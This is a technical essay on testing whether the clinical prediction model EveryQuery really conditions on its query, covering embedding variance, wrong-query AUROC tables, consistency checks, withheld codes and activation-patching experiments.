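Here sim measures how well the two vectors match. The target code appears only in *e_c*, so it explains none of the variance in the output vectors, whatever the model has learned. The output vectors can still vary with the window and the conditions.

Different codes can still rank patients differently. Suppose sim is a dot product, as in MOTOR, and two patients have output vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their scores are 2 and 1 for a code with embedding (1, 0), and 1 and 3 for a code with embedding (0, 1). So the first patient has the higher risk of the first event and the lower risk of the second.

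The published results include 16 such tasks, out of 38 for intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. Each is to predict whether something will happen within one day, provided that the record does not end that day and the patient does not die. Each patient has one output vector for all 16 tasks. EveryQuery had a higher AUROC than the autoregressive baseline on every task, averaging 0.826 against 0.646 by our calculation. Its AUROC was 0.749 for predicting the start of the antibiotic vancomycin and 0.897 for another antibiotic, meropenem.

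The next table gives the main results of the three versions. We calculated the September figures from the task lists that Chandak and colleagues published.

| Version | Patients | Tasks | EveryQuery's mean AUROC | Tasks on which it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | MIMIC-IV | 39 random codes, 30 days | 0.843 | 82% |
| May | MIMIC-IV | Random codes, up to 5 years | 0.810 | 84.6% |
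| May | NWICU | Random codes, up to 2 years | 0.753 | 61.3% |
| May | Academic medical centre | Random codes, up to 5 years | 0.729 | 58.0% |
| September | MIMIC-IV, in intensive care | 38 clinical tasks | 0.849 | 100% |
| September | NWICU, in intensive care | 27 clinical tasks | 0.866 | 67% |
| September | Academic medical centre, outpatients | 59 tasks related to type 2 diabetes | 0.849 | 97% |

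Between versions, the tasks changed from random codes to events that clinicians care about, and the groups of patients changed too, so the table can't be read as steady progress. Some tasks are easier than others. In NWICU, for instance, even the baseline averaged 0.850 on the September tasks, so EveryQuery led by less than 0.02. Finding out whether the redesign improved the predictions would require running the versions on the same tasks.

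The main text of the September paper has no analysis of the embeddings. Repeating the original analysis would require comparing queries with different windows and conditions, which don't always change the correct answer. Nine of the tasks at the academic medical centre are to predict admission to hospital within a year, and differ only in which drug the patient must not receive in the first 30 days. All nine have an AUROC of 0.741, against 0.740 without any drug condition, and the event happens to 22.2% of patients in every case. If the embeddings for these nine queries formed separate clusters, the separation would hardly improve the model's predictions.

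The September model still has to combine the query with the patient's information, but it now does so in its last step, when it compares the embedding with *e_c*. This matters because whether the model uses the query depends on the definition. The model fails by definition if "using the query" means computing a different embedding for each code, but its last step can still use the query in the sense of letting the code determine which facts about the patient affect the answer.

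### What a readout can do with an additive embedding

Only the interaction component can change where patients lie relative to one another, so measuring it may seem a better test than measuring clusters. We estimated it at about 5% of the variance in the first version, but how much that limits the model depends on the readout.

Suppose first that the interaction is exactly zero and the readout is linear, with weights *v* and a constant *k*. An additive embedding then gives the score

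$$v\cdot(m+a_p+b_q)+k=v\cdot a_p+v\cdot b_q+(v\cdot m+k)$$

The difference between two patients' scores is *v*·(*a_p* − *a_p′*), which doesn't contain *q*. This model therefore ranks the patients in the same order for every query, as does the model with one severity score.

For example, let *v*·*a_p* be 2, 1 and 0 for patients A, B and C, and let a second query lower every score by 3. The predicted risks are 88%, 73% and 50% under the first query and 27%, 12% and 5% under the second. If only A has the first event and only C has the second, the AUROC is 1 for the first query and 0 for the second, and no choice of weights can make it 1 for both.

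The readout in EveryQuery's first version is nonlinear. It is a small two-layer network with rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of these units are enough to remove the restriction.

Consider an artificial hospital where half the patients are old and half are young. All the old patients will break a hip, and all the young ones will give birth. The embedding has two entries. The first, *a*, is 1 for an old patient and −1 for a young one. The second, *b*, is 1 for the query about hips and −1 for the query about births. The readout computes

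$$|a+b|=\max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)$$

| Patient | Query | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Hip fracture | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Old | Birth | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Young | Hip fracture | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Young | Birth | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |

All four answers are right, and each depends on the query and the patient together. Neither helps alone, because each event happens to half the patients and each patient has one of the two events. Yet the embedding (*a*, *b*) is additive, so its interaction is zero. If we double the second entry, the embedding also groups by query, with the query accounting for 80% of the variance and the patient for 20%. Halving the readout's weights on that entry keeps the answers unchanged.

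The same trick works for more than two events. Let *s_k* be the patient's risk of event *k*, between 0 and 1, and let *t_k* be 1 for the event in question and 0 for all others. The readout

$$\sum_k \max(0,\; s_k+t_k-1)$$

returns the risk of the event in question, because every other term is max(0, *s_k* − 1), which is 0. The embedding contains all the patient's risks whatever the query, with a label beside them. This is the selector over a fixed summary that Chandak and colleagues believe they have ruled out, and its embeddings can group by query as strongly as we like.

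This selector needs a separate entry and a separate unit for each event, but EveryQuery has only 768 entries for about 10,000 training codes. It can't store all the risks this way, so its earlier layers may well do some of the selecting. I give this argument only moderate weight, because the risks of related codes rise and fall together and a few hundred numbers might summarise most of them.

A large interaction between patient and query wouldn't show that the model uses the query. An embedding could contain a third entry that depends on the combination of patient and query, and the readout could give that entry a weight of zero. The interaction might then account for most of the variance without affecting any answer.

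### Equal roles and unequal variance

We chose the lengths in these examples by hand. Networks trained in the ordinary way can also give much more variance to one feature than to another that matters just as much. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training networks to compute several unrelated features of the same input.

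Their simplest network has four layers and takes 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs two features. The easy one is the value of one particular input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. Both come from the same layer through a linear readout, so they have equal roles once the network has computed them. The researchers measured each feature's share of the variance in that layer by predicting the layer's activity from the feature's value alone. For a feature with two values, this is essentially the share that we calculated for queries and patients.

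Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report in *Representation biases* (2025) that the trained network got both features right on all new inputs, even though the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance.

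Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between embeddings with and without the hard feature, and added it to or subtracted it from each embedding. Despite the hard feature's small share, this reversed the hard answer on every input, and it did not change the easy answer. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller change than reversing the easy one, because the embeddings for the hard feature's two values were closer together.

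The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. They attribute much of what remained to the many ways a network can compute a hard feature, which can spread its variance over several patterns of activity. Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, even though the network was perfectly accurate on both.

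EveryQuery's query is an easy feature in this sense. A single input token identifies it, and a model can learn base rates from it before learning anything about patients. How the query changes the importance of a kidney test is a harder feature because it depends on a combination of inputs. So we might expect a large query effect and a small interaction even in a model that relies heavily on both. This is an analogy, and we shouldn't read much into the 5% appearing in both cases. But it does mean that a 5% interaction is no reason to think the query hardly affects how the model uses the record.

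The bias toward easy features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues found it in the simple network, transformers and image networks. But one common training method, combined with randomly switching off units at a moderate rate, eventually produced a slight bias toward the hard features. In one type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Because the bias varies, no standard factor can correct EveryQuery's shares.

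### Misleading similarity tables

The same bias can distort representational similarity analysis. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared their similarity tables. Two networks that each computed hard features could look less like each other than like a network that computed only easy ones. In a related comparison, a network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone, even though it computed both features. Using cosine similarity instead of ordinary distance gave much the same results.

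This bears on the second version of EveryQuery, where the patient tables for different codes correlated above 0.9. Suppose that a general trait, such as being in intensive care, accounts for 50% of the variance under every code, and that each code also has a trait of its own, with 5%. Half the patients have each trait, and all the traits are unrelated. If we ignore the remaining variance, the correlation between two codes' tables of squared distances is

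$$\frac{0.50^2}{0.50^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.99$$

The correlation depends on the squares of the shares, so the small trait has almost no effect on it. But a readout could base its answer entirely on that trait, and two codes with nearly identical tables would then rank patients in unrelated ways. A correlation above 0.9 therefore doesn't show whether the answers depend on the part of the arrangement that differs between codes.

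Changing the similarity measure may not help much. Lampinen and colleagues point out that ignoring variance altogether would give directions that contain only noise the same weight as the others. In their example with two outputs, all but two directions have no effect on the answers. They add that experiments which alter the embedding are stronger evidence, but that researchers usually choose what to alter with the same biased tools, so they may miss features those tools don't detect.

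They don't conclude that looking at representations is useless. The easy feature that dominated their plots did affect the network's behaviour. Similarly, EveryQuery's clusters probably reflect something the readout uses, such as how common each event is. But the most visible structure may not be the only structure, or the most important.

### Equal accuracy with different arrangements of patients

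Good answers also don't show that a model's embeddings arrange patients in a particular way. *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) illustrates this with two sets of embeddings that both predict an outcome with an AUROC of 0.95. The first set keeps patients with different kinds of anaemia apart, while the second merges them. A hospital that used the second set to look up similar patients would get misleading matches.

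The two sets are only an illustration. The researchers removed all outcome labels from their data and measured no predictive accuracy, and they leave the link between arrangement and accuracy to future work. Their experiments therefore don't support their statement that representations with similar predictive performance "were shown to differ". But no experiment is needed to show that such representations can differ. If a readout uses only the first entry of an embedding, the AUROC is the same whether the second entry records the type of anaemia or is zero for every patient.

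What they did measure is how well an embedding preserves the similarities between patients in the original data. Their correspondence score is a weighted average of several measures *M_i*:

$$S=\sum_i w_i M_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Four measures compare an embedding with the original data when the embedding has fewer entries. The first is whether neighbours in the embedding were also neighbours in the data, and the second is how many of the original neighbours remain. The other two compare the distances between all pairs of patients, one by size and the other by rank.

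Lotfian Delouee and colleagues applied the score to four blood-count datasets of 364 to 30,000 records each, comparing five neural networks with six older methods. Different methods arranged the same patients very differently, and which method scored higher depended on the dataset. A transformer called TransTab scored over 125% higher than principal component analysis on records from Iraqi hospitals, but principal component analysis scored about 40% higher than TransTab on the largest dataset.

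The size of these differences is harder to interpret, because an optimiser chooses the weights separately for each dataset to maximise the average score, with a penalty for relying too much on one measure. A measure on which most methods do well can therefore receive a large weight even if it doesn't matter to doctors.

Using the score also means assuming that the arrangement of patients in the original data is the only correct one. A model that conditions on its query should depart from that arrangement in a different way for each query. If the score were high under every query, patients would have kept roughly the same neighbours throughout, which is good for a general search for similar patients but the opposite of what Chandak and colleagues hoped to find.

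## Testing the use of a query through answers and interventions

Clusters and patient tables can look the same whether or not EveryQuery's answers depend on the query as they should, so it makes sense to test the answers directly. Chandak and colleagues did this in part by checking whether answers to related queries agree and by trying the model on codes withheld from the training queries. A more revealing test would compare the answers to each query with the outcomes for all the other queries. Even that can't show which part of an embedding produces the answers, so a researcher has to change the embedding to find out.

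### Scoring answers against the wrong outcomes

A good AUROC for kidney injury is weak evidence that a model used the query, because a general severity score might rank the patients about as well. Robotics and language models have the same problem. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and notes that such models can often complete a task without relying on the instruction. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) concluded that even the largest language models appeared to follow users' instructions but did not.

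In a wrong-query test, the researcher takes the model's predictions under query *j* and scores them against the true outcomes of query *k*:

$$A_{jk}=\text{AUROC}(\text{predictions under } j,\ \text{outcomes of } k)$$

This gives a square table of AUROCs. Published results are usually the diagonal, where *j* and *k* are the same. In the invented numbers below, the first model uses the query, while the second gives each patient one severity score whatever the query.

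| Model | Query behind the predictions | Kidney injury outcomes | Heart failure outcomes | Childbirth outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the query | Kidney injury | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Uses the query | Heart failure | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Uses the query | Childbirth | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Ignores the query | Kidney injury | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Ignores the query | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
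| Ignores the query | Childbirth | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Values should be compared down each column, since some outcomes are easier to predict than others. For the first model, the right query always gives the highest value in its column. For the second, the three rows are identical. They would stay identical even if, for each query, the model added a constant to every patient's score to match how common the event is. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so base rates can't help a model pass.

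If the test used only the kidney injury and heart failure queries, the diagonal would average about 0.87 for the first model and 0.81 for the second. The second would look like a slightly weaker model, even though it ignores the query. The childbirth query reveals this because most women about to give birth are healthy. So the test needs some queries for which the correct rankings conflict. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* likewise uses tasks that a robot can complete only by following the instruction.

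A good place to start would be the second version's predictions of transfers to a postpartum ward, which had an AUROC of at most 0.30. If its predictions for an intensive-care infusion have a similarly low AUROC when scored against the actual postpartum transfers, the model probably ranked patients by severity under both queries.

High values off the diagonal can be legitimate. Many patients have both kidney and heart disease, so even an ideal model's kidney predictions would help predict heart failure. The autoregressive baseline could provide a reference table, because its user looks for a particular code in the simulated futures and its answers therefore depend on the question.

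The test would need only about 20 minutes of prediction, because the first version takes about 30 seconds to answer one query for all the evaluation patients and there are 39 queries. The same predictions would give all 1,521 AUROCs in the table, of which only the 39 on the diagonal are published. Some columns would be noisy. Death within 30 days has a frequency of 0.05%, or seven or eight deaths among 15,000 patients, and with so few deaths the standard error of an AUROC can be around 0.1. Comparing values within a column would cancel some of this noise, because they share the same patients and outcomes.

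Chandak and colleagues don't report a wrong-query test in the main text of any of the three versions.

### Consistency between answers

The answers to some queries constrain each other. For example, a longer window should never lower the predicted risk. In the second version, this held in 92.8% to 96.1% of cases, depending on the dataset. Chandak and colleagues report 98.5% and 87.5% for the September 2026 version, but they use a different criterion, so these figures don't show whether the model became more consistent.

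The result can depend heavily on whether one counts steps or complete sequences. Eight windows give seven steps from one window to the next. A model that gets 96.1% of the steps right could get anywhere from 73% to 96% of the complete sequences right, depending on whether its errors are spread over many patients or concentrated in a few. Neither count reflects the size of a change, so a fall from 2.00% to 1.99% counts as much as one from 20% to 5%.

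The September version added a second check, which arranges codes in a hierarchy. A parent code, such as "discharge", covers all the more specific codes below it. The answer for the parent is yes if any of those events happens, so its probability should be at least as high as that of each code below it. The reported shares meeting this condition are 98.4% and 99.6%.

A model that predicted only base rates could pass both checks perfectly. Suppose it gives every patient a 1% risk of being discharged to a nursing facility within 30 days, 2% within 90 days, and 60% for any discharge within 90 days. If these are the true frequencies in one group of patients, they can't break either rule, because everyone with the narrower event also has the broader one. But the model ignores the patient's record, so its AUROC is 0.5 on every task. A model that predicted 10% for every question and patient would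 also pass, as long as ties count as consistent.

The September model has a place to store such frequencies. Its complete readout is

$$P=\sigma\big(h\cdot e_c+\beta_c\big)$$

Here *h* is the output vector, *e_c* is the target code's embedding, *β_c* is a constant that the model learns for each code, and *σ* converts log-odds into a probability. For a parent code *p* and a code *c* below it, the log-odds differ by

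$$h\cdot(e_p-e_c)+(\beta_p-\beta_c)$$

Only the first term depends on the patient. The second could be large. For example, it is about 3.7 if the parent event happens to 30% of patients, the narrower one happens to 1%, and the constants match those frequencies. Averaging each code's embedding with those of its parents also makes *e_p* and *e_c* more alike, which tends to keep the first term small. The model would then break the rule only for very unusual patients. Pairs of almost equally common events, such as the same diagnosis within 1,461 days and within 1,826 days, are a harder test.

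Because the September version accepts conditions, one could also check an equation. For an event *A* and a condition *B*,

$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

If a patient has a 10% risk of moving to intensive care, a 60% risk of a particular infusion after such a move and a 2% risk without one, the overall risk of the infusion should be 7.8%. The model can estimate each of these risks separately. To pass this test, it must get the quantities right as well as their order, but a table of population frequencies would again pass. The test can therefore reveal errors, but passing it doesn't show that a model used either the record or the query to rank patients.

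A stricter approach is to combine several answers and compare the result with what happened. The first version had to do this for readmission to hospital, which MIMIC-IV divides among 70 codes. Chandak and colleagues tried taking the highest of the 70 probabilities, and they also tried treating the 70 events as independent:

$$P(\text{readmission})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{70}(1-P_i)$$

Both methods had an AUROC of about 0.56, compared with 0.64 for the autoregressive baseline. The independence assumption is false, but the errors in the 70 answers probably matter more. When the separate probabilities are small, the formula is close to their sum, which would be correct if each patient had at most one kind of admission.

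### Codes withheld from training

A model that has learned to use queries in general should also answer some that it never received in training. In the first version, Chandak and colleagues found no measurable loss on codes withheld from the training queries, and attributed this to the geometry of the embeddings.

The task list suggests a simpler reason, which is that the medical content of the withheld queries was largely familiar to the model. Some of the withheld codes were other ranges of a quantity that the model had been trained on. For one fluid, the training range 5–10 had an AUROC of 0.920 and the withheld range 20–30 had 0.900. For one infusion, the training range 8–9 had an AUROC of 0.971 and the withheld range 6–8 had 0.965. Withheld codes presumably still appeared in patients' records, where the model could learn what they tend to occur with.

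The second version tested 100 withheld codes on each of its three datasets. The table gives the win rate, the share of tasks on which EveryQuery had a higher AUROC than the autoregressive baseline. The standard errors are our own rough estimates and assume 100 codes in each group. We count each code as one observation because results for different windows of one code are closely related.

| Dataset | Codes in training | Withheld codes | Fall (points) | Standard error of the fall |
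|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 84.6% | 74.7% | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| Academic medical centre | 58.0% | 54.5% | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| NWICU | 61.3% | 34.4% | 26.9 | 6.8 |

The fall is clear in NWICU, where the baseline won about two-thirds of the tasks with withheld codes. It is borderline in MIMIC-IV and could easily be chance at the medical centre.

Chandak and colleagues mention overfitting as a caveat, and the order of the datasets is consistent with this explanation. NWICU has by far the fewest patients and the medical centre has the most. If each model trained on about 4 million pairs, it used each NWICU patient about 190 times but each patient at the medical centre only two or three times.

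These results weaken the geometric explanation. The second version's embeddings formed clusters by code in all three datasets, including NWICU, so clustering is not enough to make the model work on new codes. A narrower explanation might still be true, that a new code works only if its embeddings lie near those of trained codes for which the same facts about the patient matter. One could test this by measuring the distance from each withheld code's average embedding to the nearest trained code's, and checking whether the AUROC falls as the distance grows. I would expect some relationship even if the geometry had no causal effect, because a code with a close neighbour is often another range of results for a test the model saw in training.

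Win rates are also a poor measure of how much withholding codes from EveryQuery's queries hurts its performance. They depend on the baseline, which still learns every code in the records. If the baseline happened to be relatively good at predicting the withheld codes, the win rate would be lower on those codes even if withholding them had no effect on EveryQuery. A better experiment would train two EveryQuery models, each with a different half of the codes withheld, and compare their AUROCs on the same codes.

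The September version would normally have no withheld target codes, because each training window updates the answers for every code in the vocabulary. An unseen query is therefore a new combination of window and conditions.

### Swapping the query's part of an embedding

Even if EveryQuery passes the wrong-query test, it might still use the query just to select information from a fixed patient summary. Replacing only the query's average effect in an embedding can help test whether it does.

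For the first two versions of EveryQuery, the procedure would be:

1. Choose two queries, for example kidney injury (*q*) and childbirth (*q′*), and run both for one group of patients.
2. Average the embeddings under each query, at their original lengths. The difference between the two averages is *b_q′* − *b_q*.
3. Run only the kidney query for a second group of patients and save each embedding *h*(*x*, *q*) before the readout.
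4. Add the difference to each saved embedding and pass the result to the readout.
5. Compare the new answers with the model's normal answers about childbirth for the same patients, and with the patients' true outcomes.

The changed embedding is

$$\tilde h = h(x,q)-b_q+b_{q'} = m+a_x+b_{q'}+c_{xq}$$

The model's normal embedding for the childbirth query differs only in its last part, the interaction, which is *c_xq′* instead of *c_xq*.

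If the new answers rank patients as the childbirth query normally does, the patient's summary and the query's average effect are enough to produce that ranking, as they are for a selector. If the average risk moves to the level for childbirth but the ranking hardly changes, the query's average effect mainly carries the base rate, and the usual childbirth ranking must depend on the interaction between patient and query.

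To measure this, let *ℓ_q* and *ℓ_q′* be the log-odds that the model normally gives under the two queries, and let *ℓ̃* be the log-odds after the swap. The share of the change in answers that the swap reproduces is

$$R=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}_x(\tilde\ell-\ell_{q'})}{\operatorname{Var}_x(\ell_q-\ell_{q'})}$$

The variances are taken across patients, so adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds does not change *R*. *R* is 1 if the swap reproduces the childbirth answers apart from such a constant, and 0 if the new answers are no closer to the childbirth answers than the kidney answers were. In the artificial hospital from the previous section, where every old patient breaks a hip and every young one gives birth, *R* is 1 even though the interaction is zero.

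Copying the whole final embedding from the childbirth run would prove nothing, because the readout receives only that vector and would have to return the childbirth answer. Even swapping just the query's part needs a control, such as adding random vectors of the same length. A failed swap would also be hard to interpret if the new embeddings lay far from those used to train the readout.

The choice of patients matters too. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examined a robot model that doesn't follow instructions and a version that does, using 256 scenes with two instructions for each image. It used linear probes to predict which image patches belonged to the object named in the instruction. On average, about 7 patches were on that object, 7 on other objects and 66 on the background. The analysis left out the background because its label never depends on the instruction. With the background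 included, a probe that always answered "not the target" would be right for about 91% of patches. For EveryQuery, most patients will have neither kidney injury nor a birth, so the researcher should look separately at those who have only one of the two.

Activation patching applies the same idea inside the network. The researcher copies an internal vector from one run into another and sees how the answer changes. This could test the claim that the query changes how EveryQuery reads the record. The researcher would run the model on one patient under both the childbirth query and the kidney query. After some layer, they would copy the hidden state at the query position from the childbirth run into the kidney run, then let the remaining layers continue. The record's positions would keep their hidden states from the kidney run.

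Whichever layer the researcher patches, any difference between the patched run's answer and the normal childbirth answer must come from the query's effect on the record's positions. The difference is zero by design before the first layer, where the record's vectors don't yet depend on the query, and after the last, where the readout uses only the copied vector. A large difference at a middle layer would support Chandak and colleagues' claim much better than the clusters do. The test doesn't work for the September version, which puts the query after the record.

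The published analyses of EveryQuery compare its embeddings without changing them. The experiments that change embeddings used other kinds of model, including the image-and-text models that Song and colleagues steered.

### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

Language models can perform a task from examples, such as several countries followed by their capitals, or from an instruction to name the capital. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal vector that represents the task. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), Hendel and colleagues took their "task vectors" directly from the hidden states, which had a large common component across different prompts for the same task. Todd and colleagues built "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads.

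Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to find those heads. The researcher first averages each head's output at the last token over many prompts that the model answers correctly. The next step is to shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might come with Santiago, which makes the examples useless. The researcher then replaces one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measures how much this raises the probability of the correct answer:

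$$\text{effect}=P(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced})-P(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (here, 20 heads). Adding it to the hidden state in a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task.

Davidson and colleagues extended this method to instructions and tested it on 50 datasets. They replaced the shuffled examples with texts that contained no information about the task, such as encyclopedia passages or instructions for other tasks. They added each function vector about a third of the way through the network when the model was given prompts with no instruction. Accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

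The vector was the same for every input in a task, so adding it was a pure shift. The correct answers still differed from input to input, because the later layers combined the vector with each country to find its capital. This is evidence that a shift can change which facts a model uses. But these models had two-thirds of their layers left to combine the vector with the input, while EveryQuery has only a small readout after its final embedding.

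Instructions and examples relied on mostly different parts of the models, sharing only 4 to 7 of the top 20 heads. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. For some models, though, adding one of them twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. Two prompts can evidently produce the same behaviour but different internal representations.

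The token position from which a vector is extracted also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors at different tokens in the prompt and found that the effective ones came mostly from certain colon tokens. The method did not work on the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because their hidden states are so large in later layers that the added vector was too weak. A failed swap in EveryQuery would be similarly hard to interpret if the researcher had tried only one layer or strength.

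### Knowing an instruction and following it

A model may represent an instruction and still not follow it. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to predict from a language model's hidden states whether its response would follow the instruction. On new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.9. On new kinds of instruction they were close to chance, so the probes did not capture a general signal for following instructions.

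Heo and colleagues then moved the hidden states along the direction the probes had found. In one case, this raised the share of successful responses from 0.58 to 0.64, and random directions did worse. The direction therefore has a small effect on behaviour. It also seems to represent how the prompt is phrased more than how difficult the task is, so rewording a prompt may be enough to make a model follow it.

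The closest parallel to EveryQuery's clusters is in *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), in which Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues gave language models the same word with different instructions, such as to name an animal's typical colour or to state whether it can fly. They used models from three stages of training: a base model, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained further on people's preferences.

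In the first run, the researchers gave the model the instruction and the animal, and saved the hidden state at the instruction's last token. In the second, they replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied the saved hidden state to that token's position. They then measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It rose most when they copied the hidden state from particular layers, so the model forms a compact representation of the instruction before it processes the animal.

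The gain from copying two layers together was usually larger than the sum of the gains from copying each alone. For the question about flying, layers 3 and 7 worked well as a pair but poorly by themselves. Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw this pattern both in the model's raw scores and in their main measure, 1 divided by the answer's rank. The main measure alone could exaggerate it, since moving from second place to first adds 0.5 and moving from tenth to fifth adds only 0.1. Because layers can have a larger effect together, patching EveryQuery one layer at a time could underestimate the query's effect.

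Bigoulaeva and colleagues also reworded each instruction 200 times, and the hidden states formed clusters by task. The clusters probably look more distinct than they are, because the plots used linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the labelled groups. More importantly, the base model already built representations of each task, but the researchers report that only training on instructions enabled these representations to select how the later layers process the input. Copying the base model's representations also improved the answers, so they were already of some use. A model's internal states can therefore group by instruction before it has learned to use them fully.
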